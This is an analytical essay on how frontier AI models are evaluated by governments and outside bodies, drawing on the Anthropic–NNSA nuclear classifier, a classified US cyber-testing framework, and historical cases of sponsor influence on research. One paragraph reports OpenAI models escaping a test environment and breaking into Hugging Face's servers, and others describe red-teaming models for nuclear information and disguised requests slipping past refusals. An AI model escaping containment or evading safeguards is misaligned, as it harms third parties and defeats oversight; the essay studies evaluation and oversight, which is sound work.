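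Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found a way to share the results of secret work without revealing the sensitive information behind them. Their partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, so the public learned that the tests had taken place but not how the models performed.

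After about a year of this testing, the partners began building their nuclear risk classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, which would have been the most realistic test material.

The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than, say, nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The partners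 adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not give the exact number of prompts, but readers can use these percentages to estimate what share were concerning. If the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed account for its entire 3.8 percent error rate, almost three quarters of the prompts were concerning.

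The result of zero false alarms therefore rests on the remaining quarter of the prompts. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 80 were benign, and a perfect score on 80 prompts is statistically consistent with an actual false alarm rate of almost 4 percent. Even a low rate matters because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Given 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, a classifier with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten dangerous ones.

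The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic used it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic published no error rates for live use, and the test did not show how well the classifier detects deliberately disguised requests.

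Even with these gaps, outsiders can do more with this result than with the secret tests that came before it. They know the method, the approximate size of the test and both kinds of error, and none of this information helps anyone build a weapon. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Still, outsiders can't judge whether the NNSA's list covers the right dangers, so they have to rely on its expertise.

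The partnership's future became doubtful in early 2026, for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

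In August a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have announced whether their nuclear work stopped, continued or resumed. If it stopped, Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier, but without the NNSA it would have no practical way to find out whether the list of warning signs still fits newer and more capable models. A political dispute can therefore end this checking along with the partnership.

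### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The government's newer process for frontier models is classified by design. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST only consults on setting up the process.

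The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government select these partners together. The order sets no minimum period of access. Section 3 does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

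But developers might not feel entirely free to refuse. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the group's lawsuit over the framework, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export control powers ten days after the president signed the order. Within 90 minutes, the company had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary policy.

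The order covers only cyber risks, not chemical, biological or nuclear ones, where the argument for a classified test would often be stronger.

### The unpublished framework

The White House had still not published the framework by early November 2026. Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then went through the text with a larger group of companies. The group included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). So independent researchers did not know the rules, although the companies whose models the government would test did.

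Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, where only certain employees could use them and detailed logs would record who did. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. The government would then test something close to the released version, but the developer would have little time to fix a serious problem.

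The table shows how much of the process outsiders can see.

| Part of the process | What is public |
|---|---|
| Executive order | The full text |
| Cyber benchmark | Nothing; the order makes it classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Only that the NSA director decides which models meet it |
| Framework | Some terms, from anonymous sources |
| Trusted partners | No official list |
| Test results | No requirement to publish them |

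It is unclear whether the framework is classified. In early August a White House official reportedly described it as unclassified but said that this did not oblige the government to publicize it. Yet on October 30 the government withheld the text, partly under the exemption for classified information, and said it could not separate out any part that was safe to release, as Bot Mutiny reported.

These positions may be compatible. The official could have been mistaken, or part of the document could have been classified all along. The 2009 order also lets agencies classify a document after someone has asked for it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. But it would be surprising if no sentence in the seven pages were safe to publish, since officials had already gone through the document with so many companies.

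The government had been more forthcoming in September, when it gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Even then, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

The argument for a classified benchmark is serious. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. DES shows that this kind of secrecy can be honest, since the NSA was protecting a valuable method that had made the cipher stronger.

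A secret threshold is harder to defend, because a developer that doesn't know it can't tell whether the NSA has treated it and its competitors alike. Hickok noted that outsiders will have no way to know how consistently the government applies it. But disclosing the exact threshold to developers might let one of them hold a model just below it during testing, and foreign governments might learn how far American models had advanced. One compromise would be to publish a general description, such as the kinds of attack a covered model can carry out, and classify the exact scores.

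Hiding the procedure does very little for security, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who signs the decision or how a company can challenge it. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the rules for granting access, but not for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It argued that without the requested information, Congress cannot oversee the program, courts cannot review it, and companies cannot find out why they were excluded.

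Protect Democracy also compared the government's secrecy with the response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. At OpenAI's invitation, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and published their own findings. Other evaluators could learn from both accounts, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tests for that kind of failure. Protect Democracy is a party to a lawsuit, so it has a strong incentive to choose a comparison that favors its case. Still, the episode shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive material and quickly publish useful findings, at least when its owner agrees.

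Classifying information also doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Access to more models would increase this risk, and the NSA wants to see "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### What reviewers with clearances can repair

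The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) assess models independently while agencies keep the final decision. Whoever assesses the models, outside reviewers with clearances could look for errors that nobody else is allowed to look for. They could check that the benchmark's answers are correct, that it measures what a real attacker would need, and that the NSA has applied the same threshold to every company.

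Even if a few reviewers with security clearances can check a classified finding, everyone else still cannot. The public would have to trust those reviewers as well as the agency, which is an improvement only if the reviewers are competent, independent and free to disagree. Clearances can limit that freedom somewhat, because the government can withdraw them and often requires people who have seen classified material to submit what they write about it for approval before publication. A reviewer who found a serious problem might need the agency's permission to describe it.

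An agreement with the reviewers could reduce these problems. Someone other than the NSA, perhaps a congressional committee, could choose them. Their mandate should cover the whole process, from the version of the model the developer supplies to what officials do with the result, because the Skipjack review missed the flaw in Clipper as a result of its narrow mandate. They should have a deadline for their final report and the right to say publicly what they were not shown. The agency could check the report for classified facts but should not be allowed to change its conclusion, and the reviewers should be free to say if it deleted anything.

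Declassification can let outsiders test an evaluation's conclusions later, as it did five years after the Skipjack review. An AI benchmark will probably be out of date much sooner, and the government could publish old questions, thresholds and scores once they no longer help an attacker. This would come too late to affect the release of the models tested, but it would show whether the evaluators had deserved trust. Nuclear weapons information would have to be an exception, since newer AI models don't make a weapon design safe to publish.

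Researchers without clearances can find important flaws if they have something to test. Blaze found the Clipper flaw by testing a prototype, and critics of DES identified its short key from the published standard. Government evaluators could keep their benchmark classified and still ask developers to let independent researchers attack the same model's safeguards and publish their findings once the developer has had time to fix any flaws.

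## Who pays for, designs and supervises the assessment

A reviewer with a clearance can check an evaluator's work, but only after someone has paid for the tests, decided what they should cover and hired the people who ran them. A company or a government can influence an assessment through its money, its say over the questions or its authority over the staff, and each kind of influence needs a different remedy. If an agency refuses a company's money, the company may still help to write the test plan. Keeping the company out of the planning as well would not protect scientists from the influence of their own superiors.

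The best evidence on funding and on who chooses the questions comes from health research, where industries have paid for government studies of their own products. The evidence on who has authority over staff is newer and concerns the US government's AI testing center.

### Chemical industry money at two federal agencies

The American Chemistry Council is a trade group that represents most major US chemical companies. In 1999 it began a $100 million research program on how chemicals affect health and the environment, partly to build on work that federal laboratories were planning. GAO's *Federal Research* (2005) examined the agreements that the council then made with two federal research bodies.

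The council signed the first agreement in 2001 with the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It gave the institute $1.05 million for research on how chemicals in the environment affect reproduction and development, and the institute added $3.75 million. The institute funded 17 of the 52 proposals it received.

The second agreement, in 2003, was with the research office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its first call for proposals was for new ways to analyze existing data on people's exposure to chemicals. The EPA funded four projects for about $1.7 million and the council funded two for about $1 million. They paid separately because the EPA had no authority to accept gifts.

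The EPA regulates the council's members. The institute doesn't regulate anyone, but regulators use its research. Even so, neither body formally evaluated whether working with the council created a conflict of interest, because neither had a policy requiring it.

The institute's director told GAO he had been acutely aware of the danger. He talked it over informally with colleagues, NIH lawyers and officials from two outside groups, and decided that the gift created no conflict. He kept no record of this and had not heard of the assessment tools that NIH policy recommended. Several of his staff were also worried, but they did not say so when they sent the agreement to the lawyers. The lawyers therefore mainly checked whether the institute had the legal power to sign. They told GAO they could have helped with the conflict question if anyone had raised it.

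Both agencies replied that their ordinary procedures had limited the council's influence. They had set their research priorities before the agreements, advertised the grants widely, kept the council's representatives off the peer review panels and required researchers to submit their results to journals. The EPA also kept employees of the council's member companies off its panels and invited public comment on the terms. GAO considered these procedures appropriate for managing the research but not a substitute for a formal evaluation, because they were not designed to deal with conflicts of interest.

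Peer reviewers judge whether a proposal is good science, but they do not usually ask whether the agency should have taken the money or whether the call for proposals left out a more awkward question. The agencies set the broad priorities alone but chose the specific topics with the council. An impartial panel could therefore have picked the best proposals from a range of topics that the industry had helped to narrow. GAO did not find that this had happened, and it did not assess the research itself.

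The institute also announced that applicants "should" let it share their proposals with the council. It meant this as a request, but GAO thought that some qualified researchers might have taken it as a condition and not applied. Those who distrusted the chemical industry were presumably the most likely to do so. The wording could therefore have affected who did the research even if the council applied no pressure.

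GAO recommended that NIH and the EPA adopt formal policies for evaluating and managing conflicts of interest. NIH agreed, while the EPA neither agreed nor disagreed. An AI testing center could follow the same advice with little effort. Before signing an agreement with a developer, it could write down what the developer stands to gain from a good result, what the center hopes to get from the developer later, and how it will keep these interests from affecting the tests.

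### A CRADA on young children's exposure to chemicals

GAO did not look at CRADAs, although the EPA and the council had signed one about four months before GAO's report came out. The EPA announced the agreement on October 12, 2004 (EPA, 2004). Researchers would follow 60 children under three in Duval County, Florida, for two years. Families would record their use of pesticides and household products, and scientists would measure the chemicals in their homes and work out how those chemicals reached the children.

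The council's agreement with the EPA covered several household chemicals, including phthalates, brominated flame retardants and perfluorinated chemicals. The council was to provide about $2 million of the study's $9 million cost. Because a CRADA partner can contribute money, the agreement avoided the limit that had made the EPA and the council pay separately in 2003.

Critics objected to the industry's funding and to the way the researchers planned to recruit families. The researchers offered payment and other rewards, and they needed homes where people used pesticides. Critics feared that poor parents would keep using pesticides to stay in the study, while scientists recorded the children's exposure and did nothing to reduce it.

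The EPA answered that too little was known about how pesticides enter children's bodies and that the study would lead to lower exposures. In a November 9 statement, EPA (2004) listed four ethics boards that had reviewed the design, one of which had approved it only conditionally. The agency also sent the study to a new panel of outside experts and expected their report in spring 2005.

Stephen Johnson, the agency's acting administrator, canceled the study on April 8, 2005, so that report could no longer make any difference. In *Statement by Stephen L. Johnson, Acting Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, Johnson (2005) wrote that the study could not go forward whatever the reviewers concluded, and blamed "gross misrepresentation and controversy". Six months earlier, as deputy administrator, he had called such partnerships "essential". By April, two senators were threatening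 to hold up his confirmation as permanent administrator because of the study.

The EPA would have had to address the doubts about recruitment and the council's interest in the result separately, because returning the council's $2 million would not have resolved the first. Some AI assessments also raise both problems, such as experiments in which volunteers attempt part of a dangerous task with a model's help. An ethics board can decide whether the volunteers and the public are safe, but someone else has to ask whether the developer should pay for the experiment or help choose the task.

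### The alcohol trial that NIH ended in 2018

In the alcohol trial, companies discussed the design with the scientists before agreeing to pay. Many earlier studies had found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers, but critics argued that some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to have one drink a day or none.

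The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, another part of NIH, planned such a trial with 7,800 participants at 16 sites and a budget of $100 million. According to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*, five alcohol companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) were to supply $67 million over ten years.

The arrangement appeared to separate the donors from the research. The companies gave their money to the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that collects and distributes private contributions so that donors can't influence a study's design or results. In 2017 the alcohol institute's director told the New York Times that a donor had "no leverage whatsoever, no input into this study".

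But the companies had given their input years earlier. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, analyzed emails from 2013 to 2015 that NIH had published. Two researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. Companies and their trade groups then talked with the researchers and institute officials about the trial's sample size, choice of countries and safety monitoring. They also discussed whether breast cancer would be an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate a negative result. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be "worth doing".

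PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* reports that in 2014 the researchers, trying to win over alcohol companies, told executives that the trial was a "unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". They did not mention their earlier meetings with the industry when they submitted the proposal to the foundation in 2015. Peer reviewers warned that industry input could bias the findings, but a senior institute official advised the researchers to ignore those comments.

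After newspaper reports about these contacts, NIH asked a working group of its advisory committee to investigate. Experts who reviewed the design for the group found that the trial's main outcome did not include heart failure, and that the trial had too few participants and too little follow-up to assess cancer properly. The group concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

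Even a large trial can miss a harm. Suppose the researchers had divided the 7,800 participants equally, and 1 percent of the 3,900 non-drinkers, or 39 people, developed a particular cancer during the trial. If a daily drink raised the risk by a tenth, the other group would have about 43 cases. Chance alone would often produce a difference of more than four cases, so the researchers would probably report no clear effect on cancer. Readers could then conclude that a daily drink was safer than it was, even if every measurement was accurate.

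An AI assessment can go wrong in the same way if the developer steers evaluators toward the model's weaker skills. They would then report honestly that they had found little.

NIH ended the trial on June 15, 2018. The trial had enrolled 105 people between February 5 and May 10, as DAIC (2018) reported, and the institute had spent $4 million. NIH's director, Francis Collins, doubted that the results could still influence anyone's decisions. The working group had reached the same view, writing that the contacts with industry cast doubt on whether the knowledge gained "would be actionable or believable". *NIH Disbands Alcohol Clinical Trial Because of Scientific and Ethical Breaches* (2018), a blog post by a critic of the trial, quoted the passage at length.

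Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions. The lead investigator's hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said that it took the findings very seriously and that he was an experienced researcher who had led dozens of important studies (Outsourcing-Pharma, *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’*, 2018).

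Mitchell and colleagues concluded that officials, researchers and executives had produced the biased design together. An essay in the Milbank Quarterly, *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, disputes the simpler account that an industry bought the science. The institute's scientists had decided that a randomized trial was a priority, and the institute had believed for decades that moderate drinking protects the heart. The two accounts are compatible. A company has less need to corrupt an agency if it can find one that already agrees with it, and an AI developer can look for such an evaluator if it can choose among several government laboratories or private evaluators.

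In December 2018 NIH issued stricter rules on outside funding, which require officials to consider a partner's mission, the size of the gift and the risk to the agency's reputation. The size of the gift is an imperfect guide. Alcohol companies were to pay about two thirds of the cost of their trial, but they had influenced its design before they paid anything. The chemical industry's share was a little over a fifth in both the reproduction research and the study of young children, yet the study of children, like the alcohol trial, collapsed.

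### Tobacco money at Oak Ridge

A national laboratory has faced similar criticism. In the 1990s, Roger Jenkins and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked nonsmokers in 16 US cities to wear small air samplers at work and at home. They concluded that people generally breathed in more tobacco smoke at home than at work. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies had created and funded, paid for this "16 Cities" study. The industry then used the result to argue against workplace smoking bans.

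In 2006, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, three researchers at the University of California, published a critique based on internal tobacco company documents. They concluded that R.J. Reynolds had taken a large part in designing and managing the study, and that the published paper had not fully disclosed this. They also objected that the main comparison combined workplaces that restricted smoking with ones that allowed it. When they separated the two, the apparent advantage of workplaces disappeared.

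A regulator considering a smoking ban needed to know about the workplaces that would have to change, and the combined average obscured them. The average was still a legitimate measure of how much smoke the study's participants met in a typical job. The critics relied on Oak Ridge's own measurements, so they were not accusing the laboratory of faking data.

Averages can mislead in the same way when evaluators test an AI model's safeguards. If a model refuses all of 900 crude requests for help with a weapon and half of 100 cleverly disguised ones, its overall refusal rate is 95 percent, but an attacker who disguised requests that well would still succeed about half the time. The evaluators, not the developer, should therefore decide how to group the results, preferably before anyone has seen them.

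### How much sponsorship changes conclusions

Comparing many studies can give some idea of how often sponsors affect research, which individual scandals can't show. The best-known comparison is by Cochrane, an international network that summarizes medical evidence. Its review of drug and medical device studies found that those sponsored by manufacturers reached conclusions favorable to the manufacturer more often than other studies did. Standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the difference. A reader could therefore have examined each study carefully, found nothing wrong, and still come away with too favorable a view of the products.

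In alcohol research the effect is less consistent. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) compared studies that might have had industry money with studies that gave no cause for concern. It examined six outcomes, including heart disease and death from any cause, and found signs of a funding effect only for stroke. In studies with possible industry funding, drinkers had a 12 percent lower risk of stroke. In the others their risk was 7 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

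The authors called this a preliminary investigation, and it can't prove that the money caused the difference. A later analysis found a starker result in systematic reviews, which combine the findings of many studies. According to *The emperor has no clothes*, a summary of a research program on the alcohol industry, every review with links to industry funding reported benefits from low-dose drinking, while the wider literature was mixed. Authors with a history of industry funding also designed their studies differently from authors without one.

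Companies may prefer to fund scientists who already share their view. That would clear the scientists of dishonesty, but the published research would still tend to favor the sponsor.

These findings carry over only partly to AI. The most obvious difference is that developers do not appear to pay the US government to test their models. Congress funds the testing center, which receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Developers mostly contribute access to their models, and nobody seems to have measured whether relying on them for access has the same effect on evaluators as relying on them for money. The effect might be weaker, because no one's salary depends on a particular developer, or stronger, because an evaluator can replace a lost grant but cannot get an unreleased model from anyone else.

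Drug studies also have a different purpose. A manufacturer usually wants to show that a treatment works, so it needs a positive result. In a risk assessment, the favorable result is often that the evaluators found nothing, which a short search can produce. The medical figures would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how much an AI finding favors the developer, though the bias probably runs in the same direction.

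Researchers could measure the effect in AI directly by comparing what developers, governments and independent groups reported about the same model, and counting how often each found a serious weakness. Governments have not yet published enough findings for this.

A developer can also influence an evaluator's funding indirectly. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US testing center more money and support. The request wasn't improper, and the center is small enough to need the help. But an evaluator whose budget grows partly because a developer recommended the increase has some reason to keep that developer happy, and should list this among its conflicts of interest.

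### Who supervises CAISSI

Government funding protects a testing center from commercial pressure but exposes it to political pressure, because the officials who provide the money also appoint the staff. The US center's leadership and supervision changed several times in 2026. Reports of some changes are based on official statements, and reports of others on unnamed sources.

| Month in 2026 | Event | Source of the information |
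|---|---|---|
| April | The center hires a director who is fired within days; Chris Fall takes over | News reports |
| April | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invites two White House officials to help manage the center | An unnamed senior Commerce official |
| July | Fall leaves after three months; NIST's director becomes acting head | A Commerce Department spokesperson |
| October | The administration plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
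| November | The center's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure but gave no reason. Unnamed sources told Axios that Fall had resigned. A spokesperson said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the center and would run it for the time being. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

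Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a story by The Information about the October plan. The three officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center in April. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

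The Associated Press story of November 8, which ABC News carried, described a looser arrangement. According to its headline, the center's staff were already reporting to the White House, but the two former officials said only that the staff had been asked to. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It said in a general statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks.

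Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could be right. Quick communication also makes good practical sense, since a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it takes weeks to reach anyone who can act on it.

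Nobody has publicly shown that the White House changed a finding. But the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when Congress began to ask why, so outsiders can't check for changes. Political control was also possible before the White House became involved, because the Commerce Department is part of the administration and its secretary could have put pressure on the center.

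The pressure can also work against developers. President Trump had already ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so if the center reported that an Anthropic model was unusually dangerous, some readers would wonder whether the White House had wanted that result. A favorable report on a company close to the administration would raise suspicions of favoritism. Political supervision can therefore make a correct finding hard to believe, even if no official interfered with it.

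The informality of the arrangement makes the problem worse. With a formal line of authority, Congress can find out who gave an instruction and ask about it. Informal requests may leave no record. The environmental health institute's director decided to accept the chemical industry's money in undocumented conversations, so GAO could not judge whether the director had done enough. An investigator looking into the testing center in a few years could easily have the same difficulty.

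The government could keep the benefits of the center's closeness to the White House and reduce the risk of political interference. The center could brief the White House on its findings as soon as they were ready, under a written rule that no one outside the evaluation team could change them. It could also record every request from a political official to start, stop or reword an assessment, and give the record to its inspector general or a congressional committee. A director with a fixed term would find it easier to refuse such a request than one who can lose the job within days. The government could also place some testing in an FFRDC, which has its own duty of objectivity, though a sponsoring agency controls its funds.

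### What closeness to developers buys

Many evaluators would object that too much distance from developers is also dangerous, because a team that never talks to a model's engineers may miss its most capable settings and wrongly report that the model is harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best current example of what a government can gain this way. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and has attracted leading specialists despite paying less than private companies. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its testing software, Inspect.

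This position is vulnerable because the institute relies on goodwill. It lost 17 days of privileged access when the White House asked developers to withhold new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that it develop other strengths, such as helping to build a domestic industry of independent evaluators. That would also help with the conflict of interest, because an institute that did more than test unreleased models would have less to lose by annoying the companies that supply them.

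The officials who planned the alcohol trial also depended on industry. They admitted among themselves that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, and according to Mitchell and colleagues, this meant they had to persuade large corporations that the study was in the companies' interest. An evaluator who needs a developer's next model is in a similar position. But while the alcohol researchers told companies in advance what the trial would show, an AI evaluator can offer an expert search for problems that the developer would rather fix before release, which is useful without any prediction of the result.

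The British institute's vulnerability reports are some evidence that working closely with developers has not made its staff timid. But a developer has good reason to welcome a report of a flaw it can repair. A better test of an evaluator's independence is its willingness to report that a model is too dangerous to release, or that its safeguards cannot be fixed in time, which a developer would be much less pleased to hear. The public record contains few examples of such findings.

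Evaluators can take a developer's advice and still decide what to test. The developer's engineers could suggest tests and explain how to get the best performance from the model, while the evaluators choose the final list, keep some tests secret from the developer and write down beforehand what result they would consider serious. The people who negotiate access should preferably not judge the results, because they also have to think about getting access to the next model. If the developer persuades the evaluators to drop a test, the evaluators should record the request and their reasons for agreeing.

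## Sharing the evidence while reaching conclusions separately

An evaluator can more easily reject a developer's advice when written rules give the two sides separate jobs. For decades, the Health Effects Institute has taken money from both the EPA and the vehicle industry without giving either control of its conclusions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shares data and methods with the nuclear industry's research body but decides alone what they mean for regulation. Both arrangements have produced evidence that opposing sides were willing to use, but they have been slow and need more experts than most AI evaluators have.

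### An institute with two kinds of sponsor

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) was founded in 1980 to provide research on vehicle emissions. The EPA regulates those emissions and vehicle makers pay to reduce them, so each had reason to doubt research the other commissioned. According to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), HEI typically got half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines in the United States. If the companies paid equal shares, each supplied less than 2 percent of the budget, so no single company could do much damage by leaving in protest.

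An independent board governs HEI, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists directors who are mostly academics and former officials, and it does not list the EPA or a vehicle maker as any director's current employer. HEI also divides the scientific work between two committees. One plans and oversees research and the other reviews the finished studies, so the scientists who chose a project do not decide whether it succeeded.

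### Rerunning two air pollution studies

HEI's best-known test came from a dispute over whether air pollution was killing people at levels common in American cities. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 47 percent). A second study, which used American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults, found a 17 percent difference in death rates between the cities with the most and the least fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometers across).

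In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted other analysts to see the original data. Harvard University held the Six Cities records, and the Cancer Society held its own. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Both institutions asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis instead of releasing the data.

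HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work and excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study. People who had spoken publicly about the EPA's limits could still serve, depending on what they had said and how. The experts then advertised for a team to do the reanalysis. Thirteen teams applied, and the experts checked them for conflicts of interest on both sides, such as research meant to promote a position on the limits, close work with the original researchers or authorship of the EPA's scientific review. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

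Industry could still influence the questions, but only alongside its critics. HEI held a workshop for 75 people and set up an advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and nongovernmental organizations. It also presented the plan for public comment. In the alcohol trial, by contrast, companies had discussed the design with the scientists in private.

Under a memorandum signed in March 1998, Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of the original records, while Krewski's team owned the new data it produced. The team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies of the records at the end. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments alongside the report, but they took no part in the new analysis.

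Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It got 28 percent for the Six Cities study instead of 26, and 18 percent for the Cancer Society study instead of 17. The audit found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made little difference. The team could not audit the Cancer Society study's pollution data, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

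The team then changed the assumptions to see whether the link between pollution and deaths would disappear. It added factors that the published analyses had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, with little effect. Other changes weakened the link:

- The Six Cities association fell substantially, but remained statistically significant, when the team accounted for the decline in pollution during the study.
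- Neighboring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they are not fully separate pieces of evidence. Adjusting for this reduced the association in the Cancer Society data.
- Including sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, also reduced the association with fine particles.

The reanalysis largely settled whether the original researchers had made serious mistakes or relied on a convenient choice of method, but not which pollutant was responsible. Krewski's team concluded that more than one component of the pollution might be raising death rates. HEI's reviewers agreed and cautioned that no single study of this kind could establish cause. HEI's later, longer analysis of the Cancer Society data confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health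 risks from particle pollution* (2009).

The data remained private, so critics still could not run their own tests. They had to trust Krewski's team, but that was easier than trusting the original researchers because HEI had chosen the team openly and both sides funded HEI.

AI evaluators could use a similar arrangement when someone disputes a finding. The developer would still own the model and the evaluators would still own their test questions, but a new team would examine both in a secure facility. The team could first repeat a sample of the tests, then change the prompts, the grading rules or the number of attempts. This would probably reveal whether a claim that the model was safe depended on one way of grading its answers.

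The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to the report. That was fast enough for the EPA's next review of its limits, which it expected to complete in 2002, but would be far too slow for a decision about releasing an AI model.

### HEI's funding in 2026

HEI's income is no longer split so evenly between the EPA and industry. In the year to June 2025, the EPA supplied about 56 percent of HEI's $13.25 million income, and industry about 40 percent. EPA grants for HEI's main air pollution program fell from $4.30 million to $2.22 million, while EPA contracts for energy research rose from $2.38 million to $5.14 million. Industry contributed $5.25 million, almost the same as the year before.

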